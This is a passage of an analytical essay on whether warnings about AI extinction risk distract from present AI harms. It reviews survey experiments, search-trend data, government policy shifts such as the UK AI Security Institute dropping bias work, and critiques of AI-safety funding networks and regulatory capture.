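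*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with the opening lines of each story, about AI as a catastrophic danger. A second read about harms AI is already doing, and a third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

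Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated whether AI would cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed up two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

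The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read nothing. The adjusted P value measures how easily chance could produce such a difference, with a correction for the number of hypotheses (Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 in advance). Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
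| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
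| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Where they affected worries about present harms, they mostly increased them. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

The May result on impact is the exception. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, as the distraction objection predicts, though the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall didn't reappear in June. By our calculation from the published figures, the June data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. But half of the people in May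 were British and everyone in June was American, so nobody has repeated the test with British participants.

Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction, and that seems right for what they measured. But on a rating scale, a participant can give 9 out of 10 to both extinction and biased software, whereas an editor who runs a story about one on the front page has less room for the other. The table also compares extinction headlines with no headlines, although critics worry about extinction stories replacing stories about present harms. And by 2024 most participants, including those in the control group, had probably already heard a year of warnings.

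The impact ratings are also odd. People rated existential risks about the same as immediate ones, even though they were supposed to imagine that each had happened. Perhaps they didn't take the question literally, or the scale was too crude to separate a very bad outcome from the worst one possible.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, treats the experiments as evidence that AI risk warnings don't distract individuals. It leaves open whether the warnings affect funding, regulators' attention or which problems institutions take up. Having people read five headlines once in a paid survey provides little evidence about those effects.

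### Before and after the 2023 letters

In December 2023 the blogger Erich Grunewald looked for signs of distraction outside the laboratory because he was annoyed that people on both sides kept asserting an answer without checking. He worked in AI governance and said he was closer to the people worried about extinction. He gathered evidence on policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism, and called each kind weak on its own.

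His main policy example was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Swoboda and colleagues also used later. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League had warned that month that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills on issues such as deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference.

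At the British AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risks were related to existential risk and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, but weaker than the executive order's evidence against it, because international meetings have a reason to concentrate on dangers that cross borders and the organizers had left bias and misinformation to other bodies.

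He then compared Google searches from before and after the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement came out. Of 14 topics, people and organizations connected with present harms, 11 got more searches afterwards. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the pause letter, and ChatGPT was still spreading, so searches for "algorithmic bias" might have risen because of wider interest in AI. They might also have risen further if nobody had mentioned extinction.

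Grunewald used a statistical model to estimate what interest in extinction adds to interest in present harms, beyond the effect of general interest in AI, which he assumed drives both. The table gives some of his results in standard deviations, which measure how much searches for a topic usually vary.

| Search topic | Change after spring 2023 | Estimated effect of interest in extinction |
|---|---|---|
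| Copyright | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| AI ethics | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −0.5 | +0.1 |

Copyright had the largest rise of the 14 but the most negative estimated effect, while Bender had the most positive estimated effect even though searches for her fell slightly. A simple before-and-after comparison could therefore mislead in either direction. Grunewald mentioned copyright as a possible case of distraction, but discounted it because people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. His estimate for AI ethics was also negative, with a range (−0.24 to −0.02) that just excluded zero. The effect was small, but it is awkward for his conclusion because AI ethics is the critics' own field.

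The model works only if nothing else drives both kinds of interest, and Grunewald said outright that this assumption was false. For instance, a busy week of congressional hearings could lead people to look up both extinction and algorithmic bias.

Advocates for work on present harms also gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring, with sudden jumps for Meredith Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan of AI Snake Oil. All three were prominent critics of the extinction warnings, so some new followers may have come for the argument about extinction. Those followers would not necessarily read about present harms such as biased hiring software.

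The grants are easier to interpret. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000, and in August 2023 it gave a three-year grant of $1.33 million, nearly quadrupling the annual amount. Ford's annual support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a deadline.

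These figures make it hard to believe that funders abandoned present harms in 2023. But they cover only a few donors, and they don't rule out a slower change, since foundations can take months to decide on a grant. Grunewald also didn't compare them with spending on extinction risk, so the figures don't show whether present harms received a larger or smaller share of the total.

His comparison with environmentalism was less reassuring than the one explainers give. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and he thought people could reasonably complain that climate change had taken attention from it. He suspected that few people make this complaint because few environmentalists care about present damage but doubt future damage, a combination of views that is common in AI.

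### What moves the public

Some newer data suggest that extinction never took up much of the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked at search trends up to August 2025 and found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news spread about suicides linked to chatbots.

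Trippenbach and his coauthors are worried about extinction themselves. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which published one of the explainers. They wanted to know how to get the public to demand regulation, so in October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

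Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly selected messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Unlike the ratings in the Zurich experiments, this method forces people to choose between messages.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about inequality and mental health also did badly, so the public didn't simply prefer present harms to future ones. The test had no theme for discrimination by AI systems, one of the harms critics most often say is neglected. People who choose a message about jobs may not act on it. In focus groups, participants cared about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

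Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers unlike any they have experienced. The message test can't confirm any of these explanations. A skeptic would offer a simpler explanation, that most people find extinction by AI hard to believe.

Some people do respond to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% among people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard. Those least familiar with the subject changed their estimates most. But an audience with a starting median of 50% isn't much like the general public, and a talk and discussion is a stronger treatment than one sentence in a survey.

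A 2026 post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, cites a Seismic survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries as showing that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. This appears to conflict with the polls cited by Trippenbach and his coauthors, including Seismic's 2025 research, in which concern held steady at around 60%. Differences in question wording may explain the gap.

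The post also contrasts PauseAI's biggest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the petition collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a protest, so the numbers exaggerate the difference. They still give little reason to think fear of extinction has used up people's willingness to act on other AI problems.

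But warnings could still distract policymakers even if the public shows little interest. Trippenbach and his coauthors point out that when the public pays little attention to an issue, officials and organized interests largely decide what happens. A few well-connected people who talk about extinction could then change what a government works on while hardly anyone else notices.

### What governments thought the risks were

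Writing for AlgorithmWatch in April 2026, Kayser-Bril argued that this is what happened. He wrote that policymakers used to take "AI risks" to mean proven risks, and that documents from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list societal collapse among them. By September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was quoting the extinction statement.

He gave no titles, so the claim is hard to check, particularly for the Commission. The best-known American document of 2016 contradicts his wording. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report, describes a scenario in which superintelligent machines leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". People who feared that scenario noticed the passage. MIRI, which Yudkowsky founded under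 an earlier name, quoted it within days in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

The council's conclusion fits Kayser-Bril's account much better. Its members thought that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", partly because they expected general AI to be decades away. They wrote that the government's policies in the near to medium term should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified, and that dealing with existing security, privacy and safety risks was the best preparation for the speculative ones. In 2016 the council treated this overlap as a reason to leave extinction mostly aside, whereas Bengio and the Center for AI Safety later used it to defend talking about extinction. Richards and colleagues took the council's approach in 2023, arguing that work on present concerns would also help against long-term ones.

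Von der Leyen's (2023) speech to the European Parliament also partly supports Kayser-Bril. She told members not to underestimate AI's "very real threats" and then quoted the extinction statement in full, naming no other danger from AI in that part of the speech. Official language had changed since seven years earlier, when the White House treated extinction as a scenario that shouldn't drive policy.

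Kayser-Bril added that she praised the voluntary rules of American companies "a few seconds later". She did mention them, but several paragraphs later, after calling for Europe to adopt its AI Act "as soon as possible". She also wanted companies to follow the Act's principles voluntarily until it came into force. A listener would have heard extinction offered as a reason to quickly adopt a binding law that was largely about present harms.

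The technology had changed as well as the language. In 2016 a cautious official could reasonably think general AI was decades away. By September 2023, more than 100 million people had used ChatGPT. Officials may have given extinction risk higher priority because of the companies' influence, but their own surprise at what AI could do may also have contributed.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though a committee accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out.

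### Britain's institute drops bias

The clearest example of officials taking a present harm off a list comes from Britain. The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute in late 2023 and promised, in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, that it would look at everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out four priorities for testing AI models. Two of them were loss of control and societal impacts, which included biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

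On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Either they were right and the institute had never done much of the work on bias it promised in 2023, or they were wrong and it was now stopping that work. Neither is encouraging for anyone who was told that an institution built for catastrophic risks would also address present harms.

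Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that other programs in his department were dealing with bias, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social solutions to discrimination. He also cited the international safety report led by Bengio and said the country couldn't ignore risks that come from AI models themselves. The institute therefore still covered loss of control but no longer covered bias.

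That is a real trade-off between two items on an official agenda, but it is weaker evidence that talk of extinction caused the trade-off. Kyle emphasized work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the last two are clearly present harms. Much of the same press release was about economic growth, and it also announced a partnership with Anthropic. Fortune (2025) likewise treated the renaming as part of a broader turn toward growth.

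Critics of the decision mostly blamed national security. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interpreted the change as a turn toward defense. Neither group attributed the change to fear of a rogue superintelligence.

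Rishi Sunak had shared the extinction statement before his government set up the institute, so without the warnings there might have been no institute to drop its work on bias. But ministers might instead have put the same money and staff into an existing body that focused more on bias. The government did not publish how many people had been testing for bias or what they did next. That information would be better evidence than the institute's new name.

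### Did the warnings speed up other rules?

In June 2023, Bengio claimed that attention to existential risk was speeding up discussion of regulation and helping with current harms more than any previous attempt. We can now test this claim by looking at what Biden and Sunak did after the declarations he cited.

Biden followed up with an executive order that covered present harms, and Sunak with an institute that would test for one of them, discrimination. Bengio (2023) also asked the US Senate that July to speed up laws against "all current and anticipated risks and harms", so he was at least asking for what he had predicted. The records from 2023 fit his claim better than they fit the idea that concern about extinction pushed everything else off the agenda.

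But ChatGPT gave politicians a reason to regulate AI whether or not anyone mentioned extinction, and the gains were easy to reverse. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than a month before the British institute dropped bias from its work. The bills in Congress are weak evidence, since introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort.

The European AI Act is a harder case for Bengio because the Commission proposed it in 2021, two years before the letters. Von der Leyen did cite the extinction statement in a speech to argue for adopting the Act quickly. To show that the warnings affected the Act itself, a historian would need evidence that negotiators moved faster because of them, or kept a rule against discrimination that they would otherwise have dropped.

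Bengio's claim that discussion sped up is therefore plausible, but nobody has made the comparison needed for his stronger claim about previous attempts. The search data don't support him either, because searches for AI regulation did not visibly increase after the extinction statement. They rose more than two years later, after reports that a boy named Adam Raine had killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot.

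## Studies of the AI safety field's funding, culture and press coverage

Most people seldom look up AI extinction, but the topic could still matter a great deal to the few who award grants, staff congressional offices or decide whom to quote. Several researchers and reporters have studied those people and described an influence that doesn't require a conspiracy and could exist even if everyone involved were sincere.

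Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, argue that ideas about distant catastrophe receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley. They reason that worrying about superintelligence doesn't threaten a company's business, since profits continue if AI stays under control, and if it doesn't, nobody will be alive to miss them. Worrying about biased hiring software could lose the same company a customer this year. So a rich technologist who sincerely wants to help humanity may prefer to fund work on superintelligence, and people who share that worry will then find jobs more easily.

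This argument applies better to research grants than to the pause letter, because a pause would have cost companies money immediately.

### How a warning can work like a promise

A new technology needs money, staff and allies long before it works, so its developers have to persuade others with a description of the future. If an investor believes the description and funds a company, rivals may start their own companies to avoid being left behind, and a government may set up a program to keep pace with other countries. This activity makes the original description look more credible. Scholars call the study of this process the sociology of expectations. Its main lesson is that a forecast can change what people do years before anyone can check it.

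Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, recalled on the philosophy podcast Overthink that the computer scientist John McCarthy came up with the name "artificial intelligence" when he wanted money from the Rockefeller Foundation (*AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*).

Warnings can also create hype. Someone who says AI could cure every disease and someone who says it could kill everyone both tell the listener that AI will be extremely powerful. A minister who hears the warning may decide to regulate AI, or may decide that his country needs to have it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* finds the same pairing of promise and threat in a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who feared machines that "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which is also why people would want to build them.

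*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes some ways doomsday scenarios resemble hype. One is what the philosopher Alfred Nordmann called a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". A speaker says what we would have to do if AI became superintelligent, and soon people are discussing what to do and have forgotten the "if". Numbers can contribute to this, because an author who calculates that a measure would cut the risk of extinction by a given percentage also implies that someone should take that measure.

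This explains how the effect version of the hype objection could work, since readers of a warning can come away more impressed with AI whatever its writers intended. The best example is still Altman's account of how Yudkowsky, while warning about AI, helped get DeepMind funded and OpenAI started.

But fear can also drive investors away. Public fear of meltdowns did not help sell nuclear reactors. The theory explains how a warning could raise investment in AI, but we would need measurements to know how often it does.

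### A community with its own forums and prizes

Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the AI safety community in 2022 and published *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They call the group an "epistemic community", meaning people who share both values and methods of producing knowledge. They looked at four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

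They illustrate how these fit together with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and decides to work on risks from AI. She takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends her evenings reading forum posts about how to make them safer. No one deceives her, but the same community has recruited her, advised her on a career and supplied most of what she reads. Its members now work in companies, universities and policy organizations.

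On the podcast, Ahmed said that the community wasn't very big in 2022 but had generous donors and many volunteers. Its recruits mostly came from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They often posted research on forums without peer review, and others built on it quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. The community also had its own think tanks and polling organizations, which supplied figures to reporters and officials.

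Ahmed thought the community was using these institutions as designed, and was more struck by how quickly universities and public funders had gone along. In a later talk announced by UC Santa Cruz (2025), she asked how a "niche thought experiment" had become something policymakers and the news media treat as inevitable.

The Princeton group started with the grant recipients of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose business collapsed in November 2022. People on one donor's list will be connected to each other, since they have at least the donor in common. The study also deliberately leaves out the AI ethics community, so it can't show whether AI safety is unusually closed. AI ethics has its own conferences, standard readings and foundations. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network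 analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found that connections are mostly within each field and that the links between the two are fragile.

Working outside universities has some advantages. A year-long journal review is little use to someone studying a model that its maker will replace in six months. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that the field left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths.

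*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats Ahmed's study as a warning about a "monoculture" that relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials, document their claims and disclose the results of adversarial testing. Outsiders could then challenge the claims if someone paid them for their time.

### What 81 peer-reviewed papers left out

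Bareis and his coauthors examined the case for existential risk in peer-reviewed papers. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 records. They removed duplicates and papers that only mentioned the subject, which left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, using a shared list of questions about how it defined AI and handled probability and timing, and what it said about the conditions under which AI develops.

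They report that a considerable share of the papers defined dangerous AI by traits such as consciousness or sentience without showing how a machine would acquire them. Many calculated dates or probabilities. One author argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

Almost none of the papers discussed who owned the computers, where the chips came from or who was paying. The exceptions included papers by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that physical limits and scarce resources would slow progress, and by a writer named Leggett, who thought the corporate market was an uncontrollable machine that we had already built and given the single goal of a return on capital.

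Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are mostly "wishful worries", a term for problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones we've got. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They write "many" and "a considerable proportion" instead of giving counts. Ahmed found that the AI safety community publishes much of its work on forums, so 81 journal papers may not represent it well. The finding about consciousness illustrates the problem, because Bostrom's best-known example, a machine that wipes us out to make as many paperclips as possible, doesn't have to be conscious.

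They also credit Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and JD Vance with helping to move the existential risk agenda to the center of American policy, although Andreessen had spent 2023 attacking that agenda.

The gap they found on ownership and money is more useful, because a government that wanted to stop someone from training a dangerous model would need to know where the chips were. A paper that ignores who owns the chips could still be right that AI is dangerous.

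### The argument about eugenics

In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, asked where the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) came from. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Longtermists hold that our effects on the far future are among the most important things to consider.

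In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) writes that Gebru and Torres read the TESCREAL movements' leading writers, reports on their finances, and histories of eugenics. They argue that the movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism, have overlapping members, and share discriminatory attitudes, including a fixation on IQ. They also call AI utopia and AI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* adds that the movements use the language of safety to evade accountability.

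Descent from eugenics is a poor reason to reject a belief about AI. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed correlation and regression, which researchers use to measure bias in hiring software. The overlap among living people matters more. Jaiswal lists Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Andreessen among the wealthy supporters, and puts the combined contributions of these five and a few others at tens of billions of dollars. Grants for safety could account for only a small part of that.

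Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of the history, that engineers can test a system built for a particular job but nobody can design adequate tests for one that is supposed to do everything. Yudkowsky would probably agree with much of this, but he would add that such a system might kill us.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan accepts that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will transform the future and that human minds are nothing special. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to have much in common to a medieval peasant. But Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a single creed, although plenty of people who worry about AI don't accept transhumanism. People can also worry about a machine that might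 kill everyone within 30 years without holding a theory about the distant future.

Torres also complains that these movements raise money, take part in government and coach people on talking to journalists. Brennan answers that all social movements do this. Brennan mostly replies to Torres's essays for general readers and does not address the argument about testing.

### Who paid for the fellows

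Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving. In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

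Open Philanthropy did this through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Politico also listed connections to the companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested early in Anthropic. A senior Open Philanthropy employee sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

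The funders denied that any of this amounted to a conflict of interest. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said Horizon didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said its grant to OpenAI was for safety work and bought no equity, and that many people it funded on AI policy did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

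Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also said it did not expect any particular worldview.

Moskovitz's promise is a fair answer to a charge of greed, but the critics worried mainly about attention. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would give AI one burst of interest and then move on. A fellow with no financial stake could still direct that interest toward the wrong problem.

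The network that critics feared apparently helped to shape President Biden's order on AI, which also dealt with present harms. That doesn't fit the critics' story very well. Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND, told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" expected from the White House the following week, according to Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He was presumably referring to Biden's order. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring.

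Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were paying about 35% of the cost of a new fellowship program run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The program had placed six AI fellows in the Senate, two of them in offices that already had a Horizon fellow. A former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI came up with the idea for the program, and Horizon contributed $150,000 to it. The companies said they had no part in choosing the fellows.

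Senators accept this help because they have too few staff who understand technology. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. TechCongress, another fellowship, avoids company money and relies on donors such as the Ford and Knight foundations, but its fellows are outsiders too.

### Rich compared with whom?

Nobody has published a full comparison of what the different sides spend. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) compares Politico's findings with the federal lobbying of five large technology companies. *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) reports that 451 organizations lobbied on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. The forum user Espiritdescali reposted a passage from that article with figures for two nonprofits. Axios (2025) gives OpenAI's early spending, and Bloomberg Government's *The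 Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) has a recent total.

The table combines their figures with Politico's and with the grants for work on present harms that Grunewald collected.

| Who paid | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), 2019 and 2021 | $97 million |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND, spring 2023, about two-thirds of it for biosecurity | $15.5 million |
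| Open Philanthropy | Center for AI Safety, late 2022 | $5.2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | The first Horizon fellows, 2022 | Nearly $3 million |
| Ten American philanthropies | Work on present harms, promised in November 2023 | Over $200 million |
| Ford Foundation | Algorithmic Justice League, three years from August 2023 | $1.33 million |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Federal lobbying on all subjects, 2022 | Nearly $69 million |
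| Mozilla Foundation | Lobbying, 2023 | $120,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbying, 2023 | $80,000 |
| OpenAI | Lobbying, 2023 | $260,000 |
| OpenAI | Lobbying, 2024 | $1.7 million |
| Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and others | Lobbying on AI, 2025 | $130 million |

Safety groups seem to have more money than ethics groups but far less than the companies. CSET's two grants total about 73 times what Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League, though CSET is a large think tank that also works on present harms, and Ford may not be the League's only donor. Müller and Spielkamp cite a larger figure from a 2023 forum post, $336 million from Open Philanthropy for safety research. If the ten philanthropies keep their promise, they will give less than that, but an amount of the same order of magnitude.

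The lobbying figures count only conversations about specific laws. They leave out fellows, think tanks and friendly briefings, so they understate the influence of both companies and Open Philanthropy.

Large technology companies also help fund the critics' own field. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) point out in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* that these companies sponsor the leading conferences on algorithmic harm and employ many of the people who organize and attend them.

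AI safety funding may soon depend far more directly on AI companies. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, written by the organizers of an essay competition for effective altruists, says that funding "may soon skyrocket" because Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff could sell their shares and OpenAI has a new foundation. A critic would then no longer need to trace one billionaire's investments to find a financial tie, because much of the field's income would rise and fall with the value of the companies it warns about.

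Effective altruist funding might not make warnings about AI risk any more forceful. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a thread on a forum for effective altruists, one commenter relayed a complaint by the campaigner Holly Elmore. She had written that many of the movement's institutions didn't want to fund public campaigns for a pause in AI development because these could jeopardize their influence. This is a secondhand report of one campaigner's view. If she is right, those institutions favor funding warnings that would require little of AI companies.

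### Who gets quoted

Birhane and colleagues summarize two studies of which sources reporters quote. Tanner and Bryden (2023) analyzed 1,000 media articles and found that journalists covering AI quoted companies far more often than anyone else. No civil society group or campaigner was among the 25 most-quoted people and organizations. Barakat (2024) found that 67% of the quotations in the New York Times' coverage came from representatives of commercial technology companies and 6% from civil society. The coverage also tended to present industry insiders as "experts" and people from civil society as "sceptics".

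These are the best available figures to support the complaint that the press leaves critics out, but they don't show that talk of extinction is the cause. Reporters write a lot about new products and naturally quote the people who make them. The figures also don't separate executives who warned about AI from those who were announcing a chatbot.

FLI and the Center for AI Safety are also nonprofits. If Tanner and Bryden counted them as civil society, the organizations behind the two most famous warnings of 2023 didn't make the top 25 either, which would suggest that companies crowd out both groups of critics.

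### What the explainers answered

PauseAI and Yudkowsky and Soares replied to suspicion about the warnings by showing that the warnings are older than the AI companies. That is a good answer about who began them, but Ahmed was asking how the field grew later, and whether people who learned from the same books and depend on grants from the same few donors reached their views independently. If they didn't, their agreement is weaker evidence. A reader might reasonably have wanted to know that the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement about half a year after receiving a $5.2 million grant from an organization whose main donor had invested in Anthropic.

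The explainers addressed whose expertise counts mostly by listing professors. Critics often answer that these are the wrong professors, because computer scientists know little about society. Bareis and his coauthors found that computer scientists and engineers dominate the academic papers too. But Gebru and Venkatasubramanian are also computer scientists, so a reader can't tell from someone's academic field whether that person fears extinction or bias.

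On who is left out, Bengio could do little about his own wish to include everyone, since editors and Senate staff send the invitations.

The explainers also did not discuss whether their own warnings raise expectations of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares came closest when they recalled telling Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish. Altman and Musk founded it anyway, apparently more persuaded by the warning about AI than by the advice.

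The best reply to all these studies is that a field's social origins don't necessarily corrupt it. In 2009, universities were unlikely to hire people to work on the risks of superintelligence, so those who were already worried about them built their own institutions with whatever money they could find. Most new fields begin with a few friends and a patron, and some of those fields turn out to be right.

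That doesn't tell us whether people in the field could now find out that they were wrong. None of the studies described here compares the conclusions of researchers Open Philanthropy funded with those of researchers it didn't, as Goldman's example compared sponsors of cancer drug research. Critics have documented the connections and the sums but haven't shown that these changed anyone's conclusions, and the funders' denials don't rule it out. The comparison would be hard to make if few people can afford to study extinction full time without such a grant, and critics would object to that dependence itself.

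## Research on regulatory capture in AI policy

The capture objection is about laws, so it could be right even if no grant ever changed a researcher's mind. A company can profit from a rule that sincere people proposed for good reasons. Economists studied how this happens long before anyone suggested licensing AI developers, and since 2024 a few researchers have looked for it in AI policy.

### Rules that keep rivals out

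Most of this work goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He started from the government's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can ask the government to use that power to subsidize it, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices.

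Stigler used American limits on oil imports to explain why companies often prefer protection from competition to cash subsidies. The limits cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He thought refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that a subsidy attracts new companies that want a share of it. He concluded that any industry with enough political power would try to control who could enter it. When he was writing, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new major airline start up since the US government created the board in 1938.

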